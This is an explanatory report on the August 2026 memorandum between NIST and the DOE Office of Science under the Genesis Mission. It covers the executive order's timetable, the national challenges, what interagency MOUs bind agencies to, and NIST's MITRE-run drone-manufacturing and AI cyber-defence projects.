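# The August 2026 Agreement Between NIST and the DOE Office of Science on AI Under the Genesis Mission

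## What are the Genesis Mission, NIST and the DOE Office of Science?

On 4 August 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science. Such a memorandum is a written statement of how two bodies intend to work together, and it usually transfers no money by itself. The two agencies plan to coordinate their research using artificial intelligence (AI) in areas that include biotechnology, quantum science and materials. The agreement falls under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI.

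NIST works out how to measure things. The Office of Science pays for research in physics, chemistry and biology, and for the very large machines that much of this research depends on.

### NIST

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. It is part of the Department of Commerce because its original purpose was to support trade, which requires buyers and sellers in different states to mean the same thing by a kilogram or a volt. NIST's scientists maintain the national standards for such units, run atomic clocks and develop new measurement methods.

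They also produce reference materials, which are samples of substances such as steel or blood serum. NIST measures their composition carefully enough that other laboratories can check their instruments against them. Reference data serve the same purpose but consist of numbers, such as values for the properties of atoms, molecules and alloys. This work matters for AI in science because a model trained on measurements from many instruments will also learn the discrepancies between them, unless someone has calibrated the instruments against a common standard.

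NIST has no general power to regulate, and companies adopt most of its standards and guidelines voluntarily. A NIST standard is binding only when a statute, regulation or contract requires people to follow it. For example, federal law requires federal agencies to follow NIST's cryptographic standards.

The agency employs a few thousand people, most of them in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. In recent years Congress has given it between one and two billion dollars a year. Its director, Arvind Raman, is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology.

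### The DOE Office of Science

Congress created DOE in 1977 in response to the energy crisis, but the department's roots go back to the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The budget still reflects that history. The administration requested $53.9 billion for DOE in fiscal year 2027, including $32.8 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after nuclear weapons, and $7.1 billion for the Office of Science.

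The DOE Office of Science is the largest federal supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the Office's fiscal 2026 budget at $8.25 billion, which supports more than 21,000 researchers at over 300 institutions and DOE's 17 national laboratories. The Office oversees ten of those laboratories, including Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

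Much of the money goes to user facilities, which are large instruments or computers that outside scientists can apply to use. For example, a chemist can take a sample of a new battery material to one of the Office's five X-ray light sources and collect data that no university laboratory could produce. DOE counts 27 user facilities and nearly 40,000 users a year. The House Science Committee counted 28 facilities, and the extra one may be the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which stopped running in fiscal 2026.

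The fields in the agreement with NIST fall under several of the Office's programmes. Basic Energy Sciences, the largest at about $2.5 billion, covers materials and chemistry. Biological and Environmental Research covers plant and microbial biotechnology outside medicine. Advanced Scientific Computing Research runs the supercomputers. Most of the programmes fund some quantum science, which has no programme of its own.

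Chris Wright has been Secretary of Energy since February 2025. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, reports to him and oversees the Office of Science and some smaller offices. Gil has also run the Genesis Mission at DOE day to day since its launch.

### Executive Order 14363

The Mission is based on the White House's five-page *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which Trump signed on 24 November 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can assign work and set dates, but it cannot create funding or legal authority, as *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) pointed out. A later president can also revoke it. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that to last, the Mission needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law establishing it.

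The Mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from a DOE press release, not the order. McKenzie (2025) quoted the release in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* the day after the signing. The order has only general aims, such as dramatically accelerating discovery.

Section 2 makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for "implementing the Mission within DOE" and says the Secretary may pick a senior political appointee to oversee daily operations. It assigns "general leadership" to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, in effect the White House science adviser. This role includes coordinating the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency body for science policy. Michael Kratsios holds the post and also directs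 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

In section 3 the Secretary receives the main construction job, the American Science and Security Platform. This is to be a shared system with six parts:

- high-performance computing, both in the national laboratories and in secure commercial-style clouds;
- AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps;
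- computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for optimising designs;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to datasets, whether federal, open, proprietary or synthetic;
- tools for autonomous or AI-assisted experiments and manufacturing.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The Mission's first list of target problems, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, includes a proposal for agents that would invent and test ways of purifying plutonium, then pass only the best options to scientists for review.

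A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Scientific foundation models are narrower than the models behind general chatbots. DOE wants to train one for radioactive waste clean-up, using more than thirty years of operating records from its processing plants, so that engineers can predict how a process that works in the laboratory will behave at full scale.

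A *digital twin* is a computer model of a real machine, process or system that operators keep up to date with measurements from the original. A twin that simulated a particle accelerator's beam in real time could greatly reduce the time staff spend tuning the machine. Officials sometimes use the term more loosely. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge are using digital twins to design future fusion power plants. No commercial fusion plant exists yet to supply measurements, so these models are closer to ordinary simulations.

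The Department of Energy's fact sheet for the first anniversary, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" where the order uses "artificial intelligence", but the programme is the same.

The order also set a timetable. Counted from the day of signing, the dates fall as follows.

| Deadline | Date | What the Secretary of Energy was to do |
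|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the federal computing, storage and networking available to the Mission, and what industry could add |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies |
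| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities in DOE and other participating federal facilities, and the standards they need |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |

The science adviser's only deadline was to review the challenge list within 30 days of receiving it. The 270-day task is the least binding on the timetable, since the Secretary only had to "seek" a demonstration, and only if appropriations allowed. NIST announced its agreement 17 days before the 270-day deadline.

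Two of the order's tasks are close to NIST's usual work. The work due at 120 days included metadata and provenance tracking, meaning records of what a dataset contains and where it came from. The review due at 240 days included technical standards for experiments that an AI system directs. The order assigns neither task to NIST, and it is only an inference that NIST's expertise would be useful for them.

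The important passages for an agency outside DOE are in sections 4 and 5. The strongest is section 4(c), under which participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research aligned with the challenges. This requirement applies only if the use is consistent with the law and the agency's own mission, and if funding is available.

Section 5 of the White House order directs the science adviser to convene the relevant agencies and help them align their AI programmes, datasets and research with the Mission's objectives, while avoiding duplication and making their systems work together. The agencies are also to identify useful data, plan how to connect their data and infrastructure to the Mission and how to resource that work, and launch joint funding calls or prizes. Finally, the adviser is to set up ways of coordinating research funding and experimental resources between agencies. An MOU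 between two agencies fits this last item well, but the order does not require one.

Sokhansanj and Arnold concluded that the coordination between agencies is "more aspirational" than the rest of the order, because the order directs only DOE to take specific actions. Their reading seems right in practice, though it is slightly too strong given the "shall" in section 4(c). Agencies outside DOE and the White House have no deadlines and can cite their own missions or budgets as reasons not to act, and under section 7 nobody can enforce the order in court.

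A White House statement issued the same day as the order, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, lists NIST, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health as key agencies for the science adviser to coordinate. The order itself names neither NIST nor the Department of Commerce, but the statement shows that the administration had NIST in mind as a partner from the start, a little over eight months before the agreement.

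### Who leads the Mission

Accounts conflict over who leads the Genesis Mission. At the launch, McKenzie reported that DOE would lead, with Gil as director. When DOE published its first challenges, an announcement on Brookhaven National Laboratory's website gave Gil the title "Genesis Mission Lead". By the Mission's summit in July 2026, officials quoted in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) called the Mission "led by the White House" and said it began at DOE. Two weeks later, NIST named OSTP as the leader.

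DOE's own documents also describe the Mission's leadership differently. Its model contract for Mission funding, *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (Department of Energy, 2026), puts the Mission under the joint leadership of DOE and OSTP. The department's website, in *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), lists Gil as "DOE's director for the Genesis Mission", a more modest title than the one in the first announcement. In November 2026, the Department of Energy wrote that it leads the Mission "in coordination with" the science adviser. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, likewise called the effort DOE-led and Gil its leader.

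The order supports both descriptions because it divides the roles. DOE builds and operates the Platform, and the order gave the Energy Secretary nearly every task with a deadline, so anyone who looks at where the work happens will call the Mission DOE's. But section 2 makes the Secretary responsible for the Mission "within DOE", while the science adviser is responsible for bringing in other agencies, such as NASA, the health agencies and NIST. More agencies have since joined. The White House counted more than 15 participating agencies in July 2026, and DOE counted 20 in November. The White House would naturally claim more of the leadership as that number grew, and each office has an obvious interest in taking credit.

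NIST's place in the wider effort depends on Kratsios's coordination, while DOE owns the supercomputers and X-ray sources that NIST scientists might want to use. An agreement with the Office of Science addresses access to those facilities.

### The National Science and Technology Challenges

The challenges are the official list of problems the Mission is to address. They matter to participating agencies because section 4(c) ties use of the Platform to them. DOE published 26 challenges in February 2026, and the list has had 33 since July.

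Every entry in both versions has the same four parts. The "Challenge" is the problem, and the "AI Solution" is how AI might help. The "Justification" explains why the government, and which part of it, is well placed to do the work, and the "National Impact" is the expected benefit. In the entry on the electric grid, the challenge is that demand from data centres, factories and electrification is rising faster than the grid can comfortably handle. The proposed solution is to apply machine learning to newly combined planning and operations data, aiming to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. The justification is that utilities hold the data but are reluctant to take risks, while DOE has the computers and the test sites. The expected impact is cheaper and more dependable power.

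Few entries are as specific as that. The nuclear energy entry has targets of schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs cut by more than half, and the drug discovery entry has a goal of halving development times in ten years. Many of the others list acceleration as a goal without giving an amount or a baseline, and no entry includes a budget.

The newer list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, sorts the 33 entries into five groups. Four entries are about health, five about industrial strength, seven about infrastructure and energy, eight about scientific discovery, and nine about threats to the nation. The discovery group includes quantum systems, materials design and autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The industrial group includes manufacturing and industrial biotechnology. Six of the nine entries on threats concern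 nuclear weapons, materials or emergencies, which are mainly the responsibility of the NNSA, not the Office of Science.

The number of entries grew from 26 to 33. A comparison of the two texts suggests that officials added ten entries and merged four older ones about the nuclear weapons complex into one. The new entries are the four on health and six others, on predicting living systems, data from space missions, biological threats, weapon design, software security, and operations in space. Other entries changed in scope. For example, an entry on buildings expanded to cover infrastructure in general, including roads, ports and runways, once the Department of Transportation was involved.

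In its July announcement, the White House included a challenge on stewardship of natural resources, under the Department of the Interior, that is not among the 33 published challenges.

The authorship also changed. In February, each justification was an argument for DOE, usually that its laboratories, data and computers made it uniquely suited to the problem. More than 15 agencies developed the July version, and its new entries mostly divide the work among several of them. For the causes of chronic disease, the health department provides long-running patient studies, the Environmental Protection Agency provides chemical monitoring data, the National Science Foundation provides basic research on methods, and DOE provides computing and autonomous laboratories. Many of the older entries are unchanged, and the justification for the one on materials design still mentions only DOE.

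This may affect when section 4(c) began to apply. Agencies are to use the Platform once there is an "expanded list" that includes challenges proposed by agencies other than DOE. The July list fits that description much better than the February one. If it is the list the order refers to, the instruction took effect only about two weeks before NIST announced that it was joining.

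## What does the agreement say, and what does it bind the agencies to?

Neither agency appears to have published the memorandum. The fullest account is a NIST press release from 4 August 2026, and more than half of its roughly 500 words are about two of NIST's own projects. The best available guide to the memorandum's contents is a public 2024 memorandum between NIST and DOE. If the new agreement follows that one, it creates no legal duties and transfers no money.

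### The announcement

The memorandum is between NIST and the DOE Office of Science, not DOE as a whole. According to NIST, it establishes "a collaboration to use AI-accelerated innovation" on the Genesis Mission's national challenges, and signing it formalises NIST's commitment to the Mission's ten-year productivity goal.

In its one sentence on the agreement's substance, NIST said the two agencies will be able to coordinate their efforts and use their complementary resources in areas "including biotechnology, quantum science, and materials design and discovery". These fields are examples, and NIST named no project, dataset or instrument in any of them. It also did not say which resources it meant. DOE's X-ray sources and supercomputers and NIST's reference data are the likely candidates, judging by what each agency owns.

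The rest of the announcement is mostly about two centres that NIST funds and the nonprofit MITRE runs. One will use AI agents and robotics to raise manufacturing output, starting with drones. The other will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and repair the damage. NIST calls both two-year sprints.

Neither project is in biotechnology, quantum science or materials, and NIST mentioned no role for DOE in either. NIST wrote that it would carry them out "in support of the Genesis Mission", not under the memorandum. They are probably NIST's contribution to the wider Mission and may not involve joint work with the Office of Science.

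NIST also wrote that "additional areas of collaboration are also being discussed", but did not say who is discussing them. In *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, Bennet (2026) took this to mean talks between NIST and DOE under the memorandum. That is the natural reading, although NIST's sentence ends a paragraph about the MITRE centres.

The only official NIST quoted was its own director, Arvind Raman. DOE seems to have given the agreement little publicity. In a Genesis Mission newsletter from around the start of September, DOE's Darío Gil reviewed the previous month's news, including a new initiative on open AI models and $7.3 million for quantum projects in particle physics, but did not mention NIST. Newsletters are selective, so the omission is only weak evidence of how much the agreement matters to DOE.

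### How NIST joined the Mission

Before NIST announced the memorandum, the administration had already presented the agency as a participant in the Mission on 22 July 2026, at the first Genesis Mission Summit in Washington.

The Mission expanded beyond DOE at the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments along with the new challenges, and DOE named the first 278 research projects. The Department of Energy (2026) also reported that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, its group of outside partners, had promised more than $800 million in support. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told reporters that the expansion had been in development for "a number of months", according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

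The new participants included NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the health, transportation and interior departments, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. FedScoop counted 20 agencies in all, the same number DOE gave in November, so perhaps few or no agencies have joined since the summer. The counts are hard to compare because some participants, including NIST, are parts of larger departments.

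NIST did not attach a sum to its participation, either at the summit or in August, though several other agencies did. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. NSF announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and another $100 million to prepare datasets for AI.

The White House release from the summit includes a statement by Raman that NIST reused word for word on 4 August. Raman mentions NIST's "contribution to the Genesis Mission" and partnerships in manufacturing and cybersecurity, so NIST had settled on the subjects of its two projects at least 13 days before it announced the agreement. He does not mention DOE, the memorandum or any of the three research fields.

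NIST had joined by July, and the memorandum put part of the relationship in writing. GovCIO Media & Research was therefore imprecise in August when it called NIST the latest agency to join. It is unknown whether the two agencies had already signed the memorandum by the time of the summit.

### The missing terms

The table compares what NIST has disclosed about the new agreement with the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which covered work on AI safety. The 2024 terms indicate how these agencies write such documents, but they are not evidence of what the new agreement contains.

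| Term | 2026 agreement | 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Signing date | Unknown, but no later than 4 August | First signature 22 July 2024, last signature 22 August |
| Signatories | Unknown | DOE's under secretaries for science and for nuclear security, and NIST's director |
| Duration | Unknown | Five years, renewable by written agreement |
| Early exit | Unknown | By mutual consent at any time, or on 30 days' notice |
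| Money | No sum announced | No transfer; each side pays its own costs |
| Data | Unknown | General exchange of information, with separate agreements to protect proprietary or sensitive material |
| Intellectual property | Unknown | No clause on patents or copyright |
| Management | Unknown | A named coordinator on each side, with meetings expected at least once a year |

In 2024 the two sides planned to announce their agreement within 30 days of signing it. If they followed the same schedule this time, they signed no earlier than 5 July, but this is unconfirmed.

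The gaps on data and intellectual property matter most for research. NIST's scientists are federal employees, so the government normally owns what they invent. Contractors run all ten of the Office of Science's laboratories and can often keep the rights to their employees' inventions. If a joint team built a better quantum sensor, the two sides would need to settle who could license it. They would also need to decide whether DOE could train AI models on NIST's unpublished measurements.

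Agencies have published such texts before. DOE posted the 2024 memorandum online. NASA (2026) announced plans with DOE for a nuclear reactor on the Moon and later added a copy of the signed memorandum to the press release. Anyone can request the NIST agreement under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What an MOU can do in law

An MOU between two federal agencies can divide the work, name the people in charge and give staff on both sides a reason to spend time on it, but it cannot give either agency a power that Congress has not granted. The 2024 text therefore cites the existing laws that allow DOE to make agreements and NIST to do research, including on AI.

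The 2024 memorandum is cautiously worded. The parties mostly "intend" to do things, such as hold regular meetings and share information about computers suitable for testing AI. Under its general provisions, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, and all the work depends on available funds and staff. One of its firmest commitments is that DOE would make its "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests for supercomputer access. A NIST team would still have had to apply, and DOE could have refused.

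A contract is different because either side can usually sue if the other breaks it. Executive agencies rarely sue each other, since they belong to the same government, and they normally settle disputes within the executive branch, even when one agency is paying the other.

Unlike an MOU of the 2024 kind, a funded interagency agreement commits money from an agency's budget. Its usual legal basis is the Economy Act, a 1932 law under which one agency can order goods or services from another and pay the actual cost. The ordering agency must have the money available and must decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that a private company could not do the job as conveniently or cheaply. The agency filling the order must be able to provide the goods or services itself or through a contractor. Once signed, the order commits a specific sum from a specific appropriation.

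Agencies cannot easily avoid this step by helping each other for free. Congress appropriates money for each agency's own purposes, and an agency generally needs legal authority to spend it on another agency's work. Joint research is easier to justify when each side pays for the part that serves its own mission, as in the 2024 memorandum.

More specific agreements therefore usually follow an MOU. If NIST wanted a DOE laboratory to spend a year simulating new alloys, for example, the MOU would help the two sides plan the project, but NIST would need a funded interagency agreement to pay for it. If NIST's scientists wanted time at one of DOE's X-ray sources, they would normally submit a proposal and sign a user agreement, as other outside scientists do. Confidential data would need its own agreement. Because contractors run the laboratories, DOE also has to direct the work through their operating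 contracts. The 2024 memorandum explicitly addressed this by requiring a separate agreement before laboratory staff could join NIST's AI safety consortium.

No such follow-up agreement between NIST and the Office of Science has become public since August 2026. Until one does, the memorandum is best understood as allowing the two agencies to plan.

An MOU can still lead to lasting work. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST set out a framework for cooperating on forensic science and supporting a national commission and a group of committees that develop standards for evidence. The Justice Department let the commission lapse in 2017, but the committees continued under NIST.

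NIST's strongest obligation to the Mission probably comes from section 4(c) of the executive order, which covers use of the Platform. A signed memorandum makes it harder for NIST to argue that it is not a participating agency, though the order's exceptions still apply.

### Other ways into the Mission

DOE had already used MOUs for the Mission, announcing them with 24 organisations on 18 December 2025. Most were companies. They included the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chipmakers AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each either had answered a DOE request for information or already had active projects with DOE and its laboratories.

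DOE described the signatories of these agreements only as "interested in collaborating" and announced no task or payment for any of them, so Kratsios overstated the agreements when he called them "24 new research partnerships". NIST's announcement is more specific. It names two projects and gives a two-year schedule, but does not indicate that either project depends on the memorandum.

The companies' legal position also differs from NIST's. NIST already takes instructions from the president, while a company has no part in a federal programme until it makes some arrangement with the government. Even a company with an MOU needs a contract or an award before DOE can pay it. For the Mission's funded projects, DOE drew up a model "other transaction agreement", a type of award exempt from many of the rules for ordinary federal contracts.

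NASA joined less formally. On the day of the summit, it announced that it was joining and "exploring how its missions, data, and expertise can support" the challenges. The White House release does not mention a memorandum for NASA or any other agency, so an agency could apparently take part without announcing one. NASA is still much more prominent than NIST in the challenges. Two of the 33 challenges are about space, and one of them draws on more than 150 petabytes of NASA data.

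### Where NIST appears in the challenges

The public documents differ on which challenges involve NIST. The White House's July release describes 18 challenges in a sentence each and lists the agencies responsible. DOE's full document covers all 33 and explains at greater length what each agency contributes.

DOE has posted two almost identical versions of this document. One, probably the later, corrects some typing errors and, in the entry on software, omits a sentence that cited the National Cybersecurity Strategy and two executive orders. In both versions, NIST appears only in the entry on biological threats.

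The table covers every challenge with a stated connection to NIST and the challenges closest to the agreement's three fields or to NIST's cybersecurity project.

| Challenge | Agencies in the White House release | Agencies in DOE's full document | Connection to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Detection and Attribution of Biological Threats | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Homeland Security, War, DOE, **NIST**, Agriculture | Health, DOE, Agriculture, **NIST**, War, Homeland Security, NSF | Named in both |
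| Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories | DOE, Health, NSF, **NIST** | DOE | Named by the White House only |
| Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing and Industrial Productivity | Not described | DOE | NIST links its drone project to it |
| Software Understanding for National Security | Not described | Homeland Security, DOE, War | Possible match for NIST's cybersecurity project |
| Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery and Use | DOE, War | DOE, War | Field in the agreement only |
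| Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI | Not described | DOE | Field in the agreement only |
| Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality | DOE | DOE | Field in the agreement only |
| Predicting Living Systems | Health, DOE, NSF, War, Agriculture | Health, DOE, NSF, War, Agriculture | Field in the agreement only |
| Scaling Biology for American Industrial Leadership | DOE, Health, NSF, War, Interior, Agriculture | DOE, Agriculture, Health, War, Interior, NSF | Field in the agreement only |

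NIST's clearest task, in the entry on biological threats, is to define the method for "verifiable synthesis screening". Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for sequences from dangerous organisms, and NIST's job is to work out how to check that this screening works.

NIST's role in autonomous laboratories is vaguer. The White House said that DOE, NIST and two other agencies would build laboratories that scientists could run from anywhere in the country. In its entry, DOE discusses only its own facilities, which it proposes as the "nucleus" of the effort. Neither text specifies what NIST would contribute.

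The August announcement appears to be the only public document that gives NIST a specific place in the Mission's work on quantum science and materials. The memorandum may have added something new, or the agencies may, just as plausibly, have listed subjects they both already study. NIST's absence from the materials entry is weak evidence against a role, because DOE is the only agency discussed there. Its absence from the quantum systems entry is slightly stronger evidence, because that entry describes what the Department of War would contribute.

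The manufacturing challenge partly fits NIST's drone project. Both involve AI systems that support human decisions on the factory floor. But the challenge mainly concerns moving new materials and chemical processes from the laboratory into production, while NIST wants to greatly increase drone production.

The cybersecurity project is harder to match to specific challenges. NIST wrote that it aligns with "several" of the challenges on emerging threats but did not name them. Of the nine challenges in that group, only the one on software is mainly about cybersecurity. The other eight cover biological threats, weapons, nuclear materials and emergencies, and space. The software challenge is about finding out what a program can do before anyone relies on it, whereas NIST wants agents that respond to attacks at very high speed. The challenge on the electric grid also mentions security, but it belongs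 to the group on infrastructure and energy.

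## What are the two projects NIST is contributing?

NIST is contributing two projects, one on drone production and one on cyber defence. Both belong to research centres that NIST set up in December 2025, more than seven months before it announced the memorandum with the DOE Office of Science.

The cybersecurity project has stronger evidence, because AI systems have already found and patched many software flaws in public tests. The drone project's target, a tenfold rise in production within two years, is more speculative. AI can make a factory more productive, but growth on that scale would probably also require a lot of new equipment, parts and orders.

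### The two centres

NIST announced the two centres on 22 December 2025, along with a $20 million award to MITRE. One is the AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity, and the other is the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs both in partnership with NIST's experts, companies and universities. It also manages NIST's cybersecurity research centre, which dates to 2014 according to Manufacturing Dive.

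NIST has not disclosed how the $20 million is divided or over what period it will be spent. If each centre received half and spent it over two years, it would have $5 million a year, enough for about 20 engineers at a full cost of $250,000 each but no equipment. By comparison, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows fiscal 2026 funding of $56 million for AI, $88 million for cybersecurity and privacy, and $43 million for advanced manufacturing research. The centres can afford to build and test prototypes, but companies or other agencies would have to pay for any large expansion of production.

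NIST also wrote that it would rely on "existing resources", which suggests that it funded the centres from its current budget, without a new appropriation.

It is unclear which part of NIST supervises the work. At a March 2026 meeting of the agency's outside advisers, staff said its Information Technology Laboratory was leading efforts in cybersecurity and manufacturing, including pilot projects. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) do not name the two centres, but their subjects match, so this laboratory is probably MITRE's main counterpart.

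### What MITRE brings

MITRE (2025) listed five of its own resources that the centres would use, but did not explain how. The uses in the table are inferred from what each resource does.

| Resource | What it is | Likely use in the centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab | MITRE's facility for AI research | Building and testing agents |
| Federal AI Sandbox | An NVIDIA supercomputer on which MITRE tests AI for the government | Training and running models |
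| ATT&CK | A public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used | Defining which attacks an agent should recognise |
| CALDERA | Open-source software that carries out simulated attacks automatically | Attacking a test network to see whether an agent notices |
| ATLAS | A public catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Checking whether an attacker could deceive or take over the agents |

ATT&CK and CALDERA would be especially useful together because CALDERA can carry out a chosen series of attack methods from the ATT&CK catalogue. Researchers would then know exactly what happened on the test network and when, so they could measure how many steps an agent detected, how quickly it detected them and how often it raised a false alarm. This kind of measurement is close to NIST's usual work.

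The list has nothing specific to manufacturing, but MITRE has some experience with drones from an earlier research project, *Advanced Manufacturing of Modular, Recyclable Drones*. That project dealt with large fixed-wing drones, which do better than small multirotor aircraft on payload, endurance and cost but are harder to make, transport and store.

### What changed in August 2026

In its December announcement, NIST linked the centres to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It did not mention drones or the Genesis Mission, although Trump had launched the Mission four weeks earlier. In August 2026, NIST presented the same centres as part of the Mission, matched them to some of the Mission's challenges and added the drone project with its tenfold goal.

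NIST also began to call the projects two-year sprints. In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said at the launch that the goal was an exponential impact on manufacturing and infrastructure security within three years. Three years from the launch is December 2028, and two years from the August announcement is August 2028, so the new schedule may be only slightly faster. NIST has not given a start date for either sprint.

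The emphasis also shifted. In December, NIST wrote that the centres would develop new technology and "technology evaluations", and would reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. Its August description of the cybersecurity centre mentions only developing agents and getting organisations to adopt them. Evaluation may still be planned, since GovCIO Media & Research reported that researchers at the centres would evaluate agents for electric grids, telecommunications, water systems and healthcare.

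The memorandum has added little visible to either project so far. The centres already had funding, an operator and a purpose. The Office of Science could offer supercomputer time, and its Oak Ridge laboratory has a large programme in advanced manufacturing. The Office is a less natural partner for securing the electric grid, because Idaho National Laboratory, the DOE laboratory best known for testing the security of industrial control equipment, belongs to the Office of Nuclear Energy.

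Neither NIST nor MITRE appears to have announced any results, industrial partners or sites for the centres since the August press release. MITRE's August newsletter, *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), repeated the general aims and added that the centres should help bring manufacturing back to the United States. Four months is a short time for a research project, but the lack of named manufacturers is more surprising because the drone project cannot increase production without them.

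### The drone project

According to NIST, the manufacturing centre will use robotics and autonomous systems with a "human in the loop" to make customisable products at competitive prices. Its first project is to produce drones for civilian and military use, and NIST wants AI to "scale up production capabilities tenfold" within two years.

To grow tenfold in 24 months, output has to rise about 10% a month, since the 24th root of ten is about 1.10. At that rate, output doubles roughly every seven months. The table shows this growth for a manufacturer that starts at 1,000 drones a month.

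| Month | Multiple of starting output | Drones per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 3,200 |
| 18 | 5.6 | 5,600 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 10,000 |

About three quarters of the increase comes in the second year, so a project exactly on schedule could look unimpressive after twelve months. Real factories also grow less smoothly than this, because a new production line or second shift adds a lot of capacity at once.

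NIST has not given a starting point for the tenfold increase, so it is unclear how ambitious the goal is. It could mean taking a pilot line from ten drones a day to a hundred, or raising output tenfold across the whole American drone industry. An industry-wide increase is hard to imagine on this budget. The pilot line seems more realistic, particularly since NIST wants the project to yield strategies that other manufacturers can copy.

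#### How AI could raise output

To make a small drone, workers attach motors and electronics to a frame, solder the connections, load the software, calibrate the sensors and test-fly the drone. Daily output depends on how fast the production line runs, how many hours it runs and what share of the drones pass inspection.

Suppose a production line makes ten drones an hour for eight hours a day, and 80% of them pass. It produces 64 good drones a day, so a tenfold increase would be 640. Running the line around the clock would raise output to 192, and also raising the pass rate to 95% would bring it to 228. The line would still have to run 2.8 times as fast, at about 28 drones an hour. Tenfold growth is therefore possible in principle without a tenfold improvement in any one thing, but it requires several large improvements together.

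Robots could help with the hours and the speed. One person might supervise several robots at night and step in when a part jams or a robot cannot work out the next step. This is roughly what a human in the loop means in a factory, although NIST has not said which decisions it would leave to people. The labour saved depends on how often the robots need help, and would be small if each one needed a full-time supervisor.

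AI agents could improve the pass rate and reduce the time the line stands idle. When drones start to fail their flight tests, an agent could compare the failures with production records and find, for example, that nearly all the failed drones came from one soldering station after a change of supplier. It could also reschedule work around a broken machine or a late delivery.

Agents may help most when a product's design changes. Factories have traditionally automated the production of things that stay the same for years, such as car parts, because engineers have to reprogram the robots whenever the product changes. Drone designs can change within months, especially in wartime. If an agent could write and check most of the new robot instructions, automation would make sense for much shorter production runs. Shorter runs would also fit NIST's interest in customisable products.

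A digital twin would let engineers try such changes before stopping the real line. For instance, it would use measured times and failure rates from each station to estimate how a second soldering robot would affect output. Engineers need such estimates because the slowest station limits the whole line. If each drone needs a six-minute test flight and only one can fly at a time, the line cannot exceed ten drones an hour, however fast the robots assemble them.

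Some of these methods already work in other industries. Manufacturing USA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an inspection system at the carmaker Stellantis that combines AI-driven 3D scanning with robots that work beside people. The system reduces inspection backlogs and detects earlier when a process is drifting out of tolerance. Its developers were extending it to seven more parts across 12 plants. This example supports the idea that AI can remove a particular bottleneck, but it is far from showing a tenfold gain, because inspection is only one step in production and the report gives no figure for the system's effect on output.

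#### Parts and orders

A faster assembly line also needs more parts. Most small drones have four motors, so 30,000 drones need 120,000 motors and 300,000 drones need 1.2 million. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon requires American-made components in its main programme for small drones, which forces companies to develop domestic sources of the motors and lithium batteries they used to buy from China. AI could help a motor factory much as it could help a drone factory, but that would be another project with its own machines and workers. Suppliers would also need magnets and battery materials, and China dominates the processing of both.

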